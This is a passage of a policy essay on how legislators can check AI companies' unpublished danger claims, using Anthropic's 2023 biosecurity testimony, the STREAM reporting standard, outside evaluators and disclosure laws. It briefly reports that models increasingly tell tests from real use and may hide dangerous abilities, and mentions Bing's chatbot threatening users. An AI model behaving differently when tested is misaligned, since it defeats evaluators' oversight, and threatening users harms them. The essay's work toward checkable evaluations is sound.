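The warning raises her estimate by only about seven percentage points, because she would have expected to hear it in most cases anyway. Now suppose that she hears instead from an independent tester, who would report danger with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.1 if it is not:

P(danger | independent check) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

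If the company warns of a problem first, the estimate rises to about 77 percent if the tester then agrees and falls to about 4 percent if the tester disagrees. These figures assume that their errors are independent. If both rely on the same contractor or the same flawed questions, the tester's result should change the estimate less.

The 0.6 is the number that matters most to the value of the warning, as the table shows.

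| Chance of a warning if there is no danger | Senator's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 43% |
| 0.1 | 69% |

The 0.6 includes honest mistakes, so it is not the probability that the company is lying. Suppose a company runs four tests for the same danger and warns Congress if any of them looks alarming. If each test has a 20 percent chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent. A sincere company could easily reach 0.6 this way without noticing.

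Commercial benefits increase the number, as does a policy of raising the alarm whenever tests cannot rule out a danger. The number also increases if nobody can refute the warning. If no attack occurs, a company can credit its safeguards, and if outsiders find no uplift, it can say they didn't have the right version of the model.

An unpublished finding is more credible if the company promised in advance which results would lead to a warning and which would not. It is also more credible if the company has a record of publishing reassuring results. Anthropic has some such record, including its 2025 report that its models could not reliably guide novices. Outside reviewers who are free to publish a disagreement add further credibility, because the company risks embarrassment if it overstates a finding. An oath, one of the things the senators relied on in 2023, reduces only the risk of lying.

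A company's silence is also evidence, so with the original numbers, a senator who heard no warning should lower her estimate of the chance of danger from 20 percent to about 6 percent. This holds only if the company would disclose a real danger, and companies do not always explain their failures. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023.

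Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often tell a test from real use, so testers may not discover dangerous abilities before release. An unpublished claim that a model is safe therefore deserves at least as much suspicion as an unpublished claim that it is dangerous.

### Should legislators act before they have proof?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Evidence about the risks of AI arrives slowly while the systems improve quickly. Governments that act early may get stuck with rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

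This became a political dispute in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science." The same month, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, the statement with 17 signatories, that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. They feared that major legislation might do more harm than good if it was written without a clear understanding of the risks.

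Transformer observed that many people who called for evidence-based policy were sceptical of catastrophic risks and critical of SB 1047. They implied that lawmakers should not act on those risks until researchers knew more.

Casper and colleagues replied that too high a standard of evidence can prevent anyone from collecting the evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation but is a reason to adopt process regulation, because process rules produce information and usually cost less.

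They add that companies without a duty to document dangers have a reason not to write them down. Lawyers commonly warn businesses that an engineer's email about a possible fault can help the other side in court. If Congress waits for internal records before it acts, it may find that the companies kept none.

The two camps were closer than the quarrel over SB 1047 made them seem, since someone can doubt a claim and still want rules that would test it. The signatories of the 2024 statement also wanted more transparency and an early warning system, and they proposed a plan to match possible discoveries about AI to policy responses. Casper called several of their milestones too vague to use, but he and Rishi Bommasani, the statement's first author, both co-wrote the review that found the evidence on AI and biology weak.

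Bommasani was later a lead writer of a report for Newsom, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) adopted the motto "trust but verify". They counted predictions and simulations as evidence, pointing out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause great harm. They also recommended third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, also favoured policies that make frontier developers report more.

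1a3orn raised a more difficult objection in reply to a commenter who had suggested temporary regulation while researchers improved their tests. 1a3orn argued that such rules rarely stay temporary, because regulators avoid risk and tend to add restrictions. Casper and colleagues respond to this kind of worry by saying that reporting rules lead to stricter ones only if the information persuades lawmakers. That is a fair reply about reporting, but it does not help a developer whose model a "temporary" law has banned. An expiry date would give that developer more protection, though Congress could still extend the law.

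A simple rule shows why different measures need different amounts of evidence. If a measure costs C and would prevent a loss of L should the danger be real, it is worth taking when the probability of danger p satisfies:

p > C / L

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reporting rule costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 if the finding is true, while a ban on some models costs 50 and would prevent a loss of 100. The reporting rule is worthwhile if the finding is more than 5 percent likely to be true, and the ban if it is more than 50 percent likely. At 27 percent, after the company's warning alone, the senator should support the reporting rule and oppose the ban. At 69 percent, after an independent check, she should support both.

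The weakness of this rule is that a company could win support for nearly any law by describing a terrible enough disaster. If the ban would prevent a loss of 10,000 units, it becomes worthwhile at a probability of just 0.5 percent. 1a3orn compared the five deaths from the 2001 anthrax attacks with the lives that open models might save by speeding up cures for cancer. A commenter answered that biosecurity experts worry about billions of deaths. Anthropic's study does not help to choose between these figures, because it examined a model's knowledge, not how many people an attack would kill.

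When nobody can yet check a claim, Congress has the best case for measures that would make checking possible. These include requiring risk assessments and incident reports, giving independent testers access, and protecting employees who report problems. Casper and colleagues argue that these measures would add little burden for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have already publicly committed to some of the most demanding practices.

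Some restrictions are worthwhile even if the warning is mistaken. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would make an attack harder even for someone who had learned the methods from a textbook. The case for screening also follows from 1a3orn's comparison with uranium, since controls on materials work regardless of where an attacker got the knowledge.

Congress could also pass a stricter rule now that depends on a later finding. Amodei's proposed power to halt a model would be much easier to justify if the government could use it only after government or other independent testers had confirmed the danger. In an emergency, officials might need to act on a company's word for a few days while they checked it.

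Open models are the hardest case for this approach because nobody can take back dangerous capabilities once they are online, a point Transformer made about specialised biology tools in 2026. A government that waits for proof may therefore lose its chance to act. But this argument best supports a short delay for independent testing before release, which would burden an open developer far less than a ban based on a rival's unpublished study.

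## What disclosure would have made the claims checkable?

Anthropic could have made its July 2023 warning checkable without publishing anything useful to an attacker. Outsiders needed a precise claim, a description of how the company had tested it, and someone they trusted to read or repeat the hazardous parts of the work. Closer access lets outsiders find errors they would otherwise miss, but it costs more and exposes sensitive material to more people.

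### A precise public statement

The easiest improvement is to word a claim so that later events can prove it wrong. Amodei could have worded his warning as in the following example, where every number is invented except the closing date, which is three years after the hearing.

> We tested our best model, with its safeguards removed, on 60 tasks that our experts consider hard and necessary for a large-scale biological attack. It succeeded in 30 percent of attempts, with ten attempts per task. We also gave the tasks to 40 biology graduates, randomly assigning 20 to use the model and the internet and 20 to use only the internet. Graders who did not know who had used the model gave the two groups average scores of 34 and 27 percent, a difference of 7 points (95 percent confidence interval, −3 to 17). We will say that a model supplies the missing knowledge if, without safeguards, it raises such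 graduates' average score to 80 percent while the internet-only group stays below 40. An outside laboratory will repeat the test every six months. We estimate a 30 percent chance that any model meets this threshold by July 25, 2026.

A senator could see from this that the finding about existing models was weak, because the confidence interval includes zero. The senator's staff could also work out whether the experiment was big enough. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference d, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each group:

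n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

The invented interval implies a standard deviation (σ, a measure of how widely individual scores vary) of about 16 points. Detecting a 7-point difference would therefore take about 82 people per group, not 20. The staff could tell the senator that the result was neither alarming nor reassuring.

Naming one test would also make the forecast easy to judge, because nobody would have to choose between readings of "all the missing pieces" three years later. If no model passed, the company could not credit its safeguards, because the testers would have removed them. The forecast's Brier score would be 0.09 if no model had passed by the closing date and 0.49 if one had.

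With a statement like this, readers can tell when a forecast fails or when a witness makes it stronger under questioning, but they can't tell whether the figures are true, whether the 60 tasks are the right ones, or whether the company left out other tests it ran. An average over unnamed tasks would give an attacker almost no useful information.

Anthropic could have disclosed the wording in an afternoon. Comparing the model with the internet alone would have taken much longer, because the company had not yet done it. But Amodei could have told the senators that nobody had made this comparison, which would have helped them more than hearing that officials found the results "disquieting".

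### A public account of the method

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published two years after the hearing, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for how developers should report tests of chemical and biological dangers. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, covering the threat, the test and its grading, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's scores, the comparison group and the interpretation. For each criterion, a report gets one point if it satisfies the criterion, half a point if it meets only a stated minimum, and zero otherwise.

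STREAM fits the 2023 study imperfectly. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with scores, whereas Anthropic did red teaming. McCaslin and colleagues say that many of the criteria will also matter for red teaming, though some may need changes. Under STREAM, all the information should be in one document, but Anthropic described its work in both testimony and a blog post. Nobody could have followed the standard in 2023, but it is a good list of what an outside reader needs to know.

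Six of the criteria do not apply. Three concern automated graders, and three concern human comparison groups, which Anthropic did not have. The table scores the testimony and the post together on the other 22, giving half a point wherever a generous reader could conclude that they met the minimum.

| STREAM criterion | What Anthropic disclosed in July 2023 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Ability tested and threat | Help with hard steps towards a biological weapon; attackers described loosely | 0.5 |
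| Results that would establish or rule out danger | Nothing | 0 |
| Sample question and answer | Nothing | 0 |
| Number of questions | Nothing | 0 |
| Answer format and scoring | Nothing | 0 |
| Who wrote and checked the marking scheme | Nothing specific | 0 |
| Graders' qualifications and employer | "Top biosecurity experts" | 0 |
| Grading process | Nothing | 0 |
| Agreement between graders | Nothing | 0 |
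| Exact model version | Nothing | 0 |
| Safeguards during testing | Monitoring and enforcement tools off; experts used jailbreaks | 0.5 |
| Methods of drawing out abilities | Conversation and jailbreaks, without details | 0 |
| Average or best scores | Nothing | 0 |
| Margin of error and number of runs | Nothing | 0 |
| Results under other conditions | Safeguards reduced harmful outputs; no figures | 0.5 |
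| Reason for having no human comparison | None; a comparison was planned | 0 |
| Another measured point of comparison | None | 0 |
| Conclusions and resulting action | Early signs of risk; new safeguards added | 0.5 |
| Evidence that would have changed the conclusion | Nothing | 0 |
| Prediction of later performance | Substantial risk in two to three years | 0.5 |
| Time to study results before release | Nothing | 0 |
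| Uncertainty or disagreement among evaluators | Nothing specific | 0 |

Anthropic partly met five of the 22 criteria and fully met none, for a total of 2.5 points. A stricter scorer might give credit for only one or two of the five. For example, STREAM's criteria include a prediction about the next three to six months, but Amodei's was for two to three years ahead.

Most of the 17 gaps concern facts that an attacker could not use. The main exceptions are the sample question and the methods for bypassing the model's refusals. McCaslin and colleagues let developers black out the dangerous parts of a question. They print a mock example with the pathogen and every laboratory step removed, and a reader can still see how hard the question is. Casagrande named the testers' fields of training and their employer five months after the hearing, with no apparent harm.

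Reporting had improved by 2025, though not at every company. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from that spring. On each company's best-reported test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. Google DeepMind's share was hardly better than Anthropic's in 2023. McCaslin and Righetti had helped write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial of the standard, but two analysts scored most tests separately and the companies could object before publication.

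None of the three companies had specified what evidence would falsify its conclusions about its model. This is a serious omission for Congress, because without that specification a company can interpret almost any result as support for the conclusion it prefers.

A good methods summary lets readers find small samples, missing comparison groups, graders who knew which answers came from the model, and lenient scoring. But STREAM measures only how well a company reports a test, so even a perfectly reported test could be useless. Readers also have no way to detect false figures.

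Disclosure takes little work. McCaslin and colleagues found that many criteria need only a few sentences, and they supply a three-page template. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported that the experts who tested a later model had reached mixed conclusions. Anthropic could have made a similar statement in 2023 without revealing anything about weapons.

### A full report behind closed doors

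To judge the questions themselves, a committee could have asked Anthropic for the full study and had it read by biologists with security clearances, on its own staff or at an agency. This would have gone further than the private briefing Amodei offered.

Readers could have tested his premise that some of the necessary knowledge was not on Google or in textbooks. A biologist could have taken ten of the steps the model had filled in and spent a week looking for them online and in a good library. If the biologist had found eight, the study would have shown much less than the senators supposed.

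Readers could also have seen whether the model had supplied the hardest steps or the easiest ones, and whether the answers that graders marked as correct were correct. They would still have depended on what Anthropic put in the report, and would not have known if the company had run a second set of questions with less striking results and left it out.

This disclosure would mainly take a few weeks of specialists' time. The leak risk is higher than for a public summary because an attacker would want a list of hard steps with correct answers. A committee can reduce that risk by having people read one numbered copy in a secure room.

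The rest of Congress and the public can benefit from such a reading without seeing the report. Under STREAM, a developer loses no points for omitting a sensitive detail if it confirms that it gave the detail to an independent body and that body vouches for it. Amodei's remark that unnamed officials found the results disquieting falls well short of that standard.

### Repeating the tests

An outside evaluator who reruns the tests can find errors that don't show in the written results. Reed and colleagues give the example of the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and its models o1 and o3 both scored 59 percent. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better than o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44 percent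 and o1 scored 35. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement, although OpenAI had also used slightly different questions. OpenAI had not broken any rule, because it tested the models before SecureBio published its recommendation.

In 2023 an evaluator could have asked the same model reworded versions of Anthropic's questions, along with new questions written without seeing the company's. If the model had done well only on the original set, the result would have depended on the questions Anthropic happened to choose. The evaluator could also have tested people who had only the internet. Amodei wrote in his statement to the senators that it would be "natural for third parties and government to take a lead" in such work.

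Evaluators can still be misled if the company gives them a weaker version of the model, or if the model behaves differently during testing. Repeating a set of questions is fairly cheap, but a laboratory trial with novices is slow and expensive. The evaluator also needs a model without safeguards, which would be very dangerous if misused. An outside evaluator could work through a secure interface, as Anthropic's own experts did in 2023, so the model would never have to leave the company's servers.

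Governments already do some of this under voluntary agreements, including Anthropic's with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. But a company can leave such an agreement, and Congress learns the results only if the company or the agency passes them on. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei warned in November that one company backing out of its commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

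Time is another constraint. McCaslin and colleagues note that there were only hours or days to consider test results before some past releases. An evaluator with three days can repeat a few questions but can't design a better test.

### An outsider inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access much like an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies use embedded evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. On November 30, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. He added that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement six technology companies signed in September, recommended similar steps.

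Someone in that position in 2023 could have learned things that no report would have revealed. They could have counted the questions the experts tried and dropped, asked the researchers whether they believed in the two-to-three-year window, and found out whether the comparison with older models that Casagrande described in December already existed in July.

Embedded evaluators have weaknesses too. After a year of sharing an office with a research team, they may adopt its views. They can also miss what nobody writes down. Most importantly, they are of little use to Congress if the company can stop them from publishing or testifying. Their contract should let the company protect trade secrets and hazardous biological information, but not remove embarrassing conclusions.

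HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, objects that the evaluators would come from a circle of AI safety organisations with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. It goes too far in calling the organisations Anthropic's creatures, since a tie does not show that anyone has changed a result. But the worry about ties is fair in such a small field.

Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework contains a partial remedy. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would require each developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and would use a rating and assignment system to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Assignment matters more than the ban on ties, because an evaluator who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if they own no shares in the company.

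This is also the most expensive and riskiest kind of access. Each company would need several evaluators, and one careless or dishonest person could reveal training methods or ways around the safeguards. It would be excessive for a single claim at one hearing, but it makes more sense for a company that regularly asks legislators to believe unpublished findings.

### Claims drawn from company logs

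Outsiders can check a claim drawn from a company's logs by sampling the records. Take Anthropic's letter of June 2026, which attributed 28.8 million exchanges and about 25,000 accounts to Alibaba. An outside reviewer could draw 400 of the exchanges at random and judge each one. Suppose, with invented results, that 368 of them, or 92 percent, appear to be attempts to copy Claude. The 95 percent margin of error is:

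1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400) ≈ 2.7 percentage points

The reviewer could then tell the senators that between 25.7 and 27.3 million of the exchanges were probably attempts at copying, after reading about one in 72,000 of them. The reviewer has to draw the sample, because the company could otherwise pick the 400 clearest cases.

Deciding who owned the accounts is harder, because a reviewer who applies Anthropic's rule will repeat any mistake in it. The reviewer should test the rule on accounts whose owners are already known. If the rule wrongly flagged one innocent account in 1,000, and Anthropic ran it on 10 million accounts, it would flag about 10,000 innocent ones, or 40 percent of the 25,000. These numbers are also invented, but a company that accuses a named competitor should know the real ones.

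The last part of the check should use records from outside the company, such as payment data for 20 of the sampled accounts or, in the espionage case, one victim's network logs.

A company can also guard against suspicion that it later edited the logs by giving the committee a cryptographic hash of the files when it makes the claim. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the files' contents. If anyone changes a single record, the recalculated hash will not match. The hash takes almost no effort to produce and doesn't reveal what the logs contain, but it can't show that they were accurate in the first place.

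This kind of sampling might take a few weeks. The reviewer would see some customers' private messages and learn how the company detects abuse, so the work needs a confidentiality agreement and, where possible, records with the names removed.

### What the law requires

By December 2026, legislators in several places had made AI companies disclose more than Anthropic had to in 2023. The main laws create duties to the public and to regulators, but none requires a company to send its test results to Congress.

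| Law | Owed to the public | Owed to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; report with each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Safety framework and model reports | Safety incidents |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety procedures and tests | Critical safety incidents |
| EU AI Act | Little about test results | Documents and information on demand; access to the model for testing |

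Amodei has explained that the thinking behind the three state laws, all of which Anthropic supported, was that rules written too early might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would first give the public and scientists a better view of the risks, and legislators could then use that evidence to write narrower rules.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in their report on a new model and to state how far outside evaluators took part. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to publish something about its biology tests when it released Claude 2 in July 2023, and to mention the outside experts' role. But a summary need not include pass rates or a comparison group, so a document much like the July blog post might have satisfied the law.

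The law would not have covered Claude 2. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and outsiders estimate that even GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, used about a fifth of that. A company can therefore make a frightening claim about future models while its current models are below the limit.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable. Because it covers misleading statements, the ban is broader than federal perjury law, which does not cover literally true answers. It is unclear whether California could enforce the ban against testimony to Congress.

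SB 53 would have revealed little about the log-based claims. A critical safety incident under the law generally involves death, injury, a catastrophe or a model that deceives its own developer. A spying campaign by human hackers and the copying of a model's answers probably don't qualify.

As introduced in 2025, two other California bills dealt with who checks AI models. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify models. Amodei did not tell the senators in 2023 who had done the testing. Rules like these can help legislators judge who did a test, but they would not reveal what the testers found.

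Anthropic's June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, treated some disclosures as already required by California and New York law, although New York's law does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. Senators would have learned little more about the biology study under the New York or Illinois law than under California's, because all three rely mainly on what developers choose to put in their own reports.

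The European Commission has the strongest power to check a claim. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce demands for information from developers of general-purpose models, to test the models itself, and to fine companies that give misleading answers. It could demand the questions, scores and grading records behind a warning like Amodei's. But its powers cover models on the European market, and he told the senators that Anthropic had launched Claude 2 "for U.S. users". Most of what the Commission collects also stays confidential, so Congress could not count on seeing it.

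### What Amodei proposed in November 2026

Federal law still had no equivalent when Amodei published his proposals on November 30. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that AI legislation had largely stalled but that its prospects might improve once Democrats took control of both chambers in January. Congress already had a bipartisan bill to build on, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) had negotiated it for months.

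Anthropic's June framework would have gone further than the state laws. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. Developers would also report serious security incidents to an agency within 15 days and face civil penalties for false statements. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei also wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory.

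In November he added that developers should assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. Government agencies or third parties they license would run mandatory tests for biological, cyber and other dangers. Developers would disclose serious incidents publicly, but could give the most sensitive material to evaluators or regulators instead of publishing it. InfoCom reports that states could still pass stricter rules, and that companies would remain liable for harm even if they complied.

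If such a law had been in force in 2023, an agency might have had its own biology results before Amodei testified, and senators could have asked its director whether those results matched Amodei's. The senators would have had to ask, because the published accounts of the proposal mention evaluators, regulators and the public but no duty to inform Congress. If legislators want to read a risk assessment, the bill should give them the right to do so and a secure place to read it.

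Some legislators think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban would still require the same tests, because someone has to decide which models are too powerful. It would also give companies much more reason to make their models look weak.

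### Questions for a witness

Congress can ask better questions without a new law. Staff could send the following questions to any company that cites an unpublished finding, preferably a week before the hearing, and the committee could print the answers. A witness who cannot answer in public can say who in government has the answer.

- How many tasks were in the test, and how often did the model succeed on a single attempt?
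- Who tried the same tasks without the model, and how well did they do?
- Who graded the answers, and did they know which ones came from the model?
- Which version of the model did you test, and which safeguards were on?
- What other tests have you run for this danger, including any with reassuring results?
- What result would have led you to tell us that the danger was low, and did you write that down beforehand?
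- What exactly do you predict, by what date and with what probability, and how will we know if you were wrong?
- If the claim comes from your logs, how did you decide who was responsible, and how often does that method accuse the wrong party?
- Who else holds records of the same event, and will you help us contact them?
- Who outside your company has read the full report or repeated the work? Who paid them, and are they free to disagree with you in front of this committee?
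- Which details are too dangerous to publish, and why does that reason apply to each of them?
- Which laws are you asking for because of this finding, and would you still want them if it turned out to be wrong?
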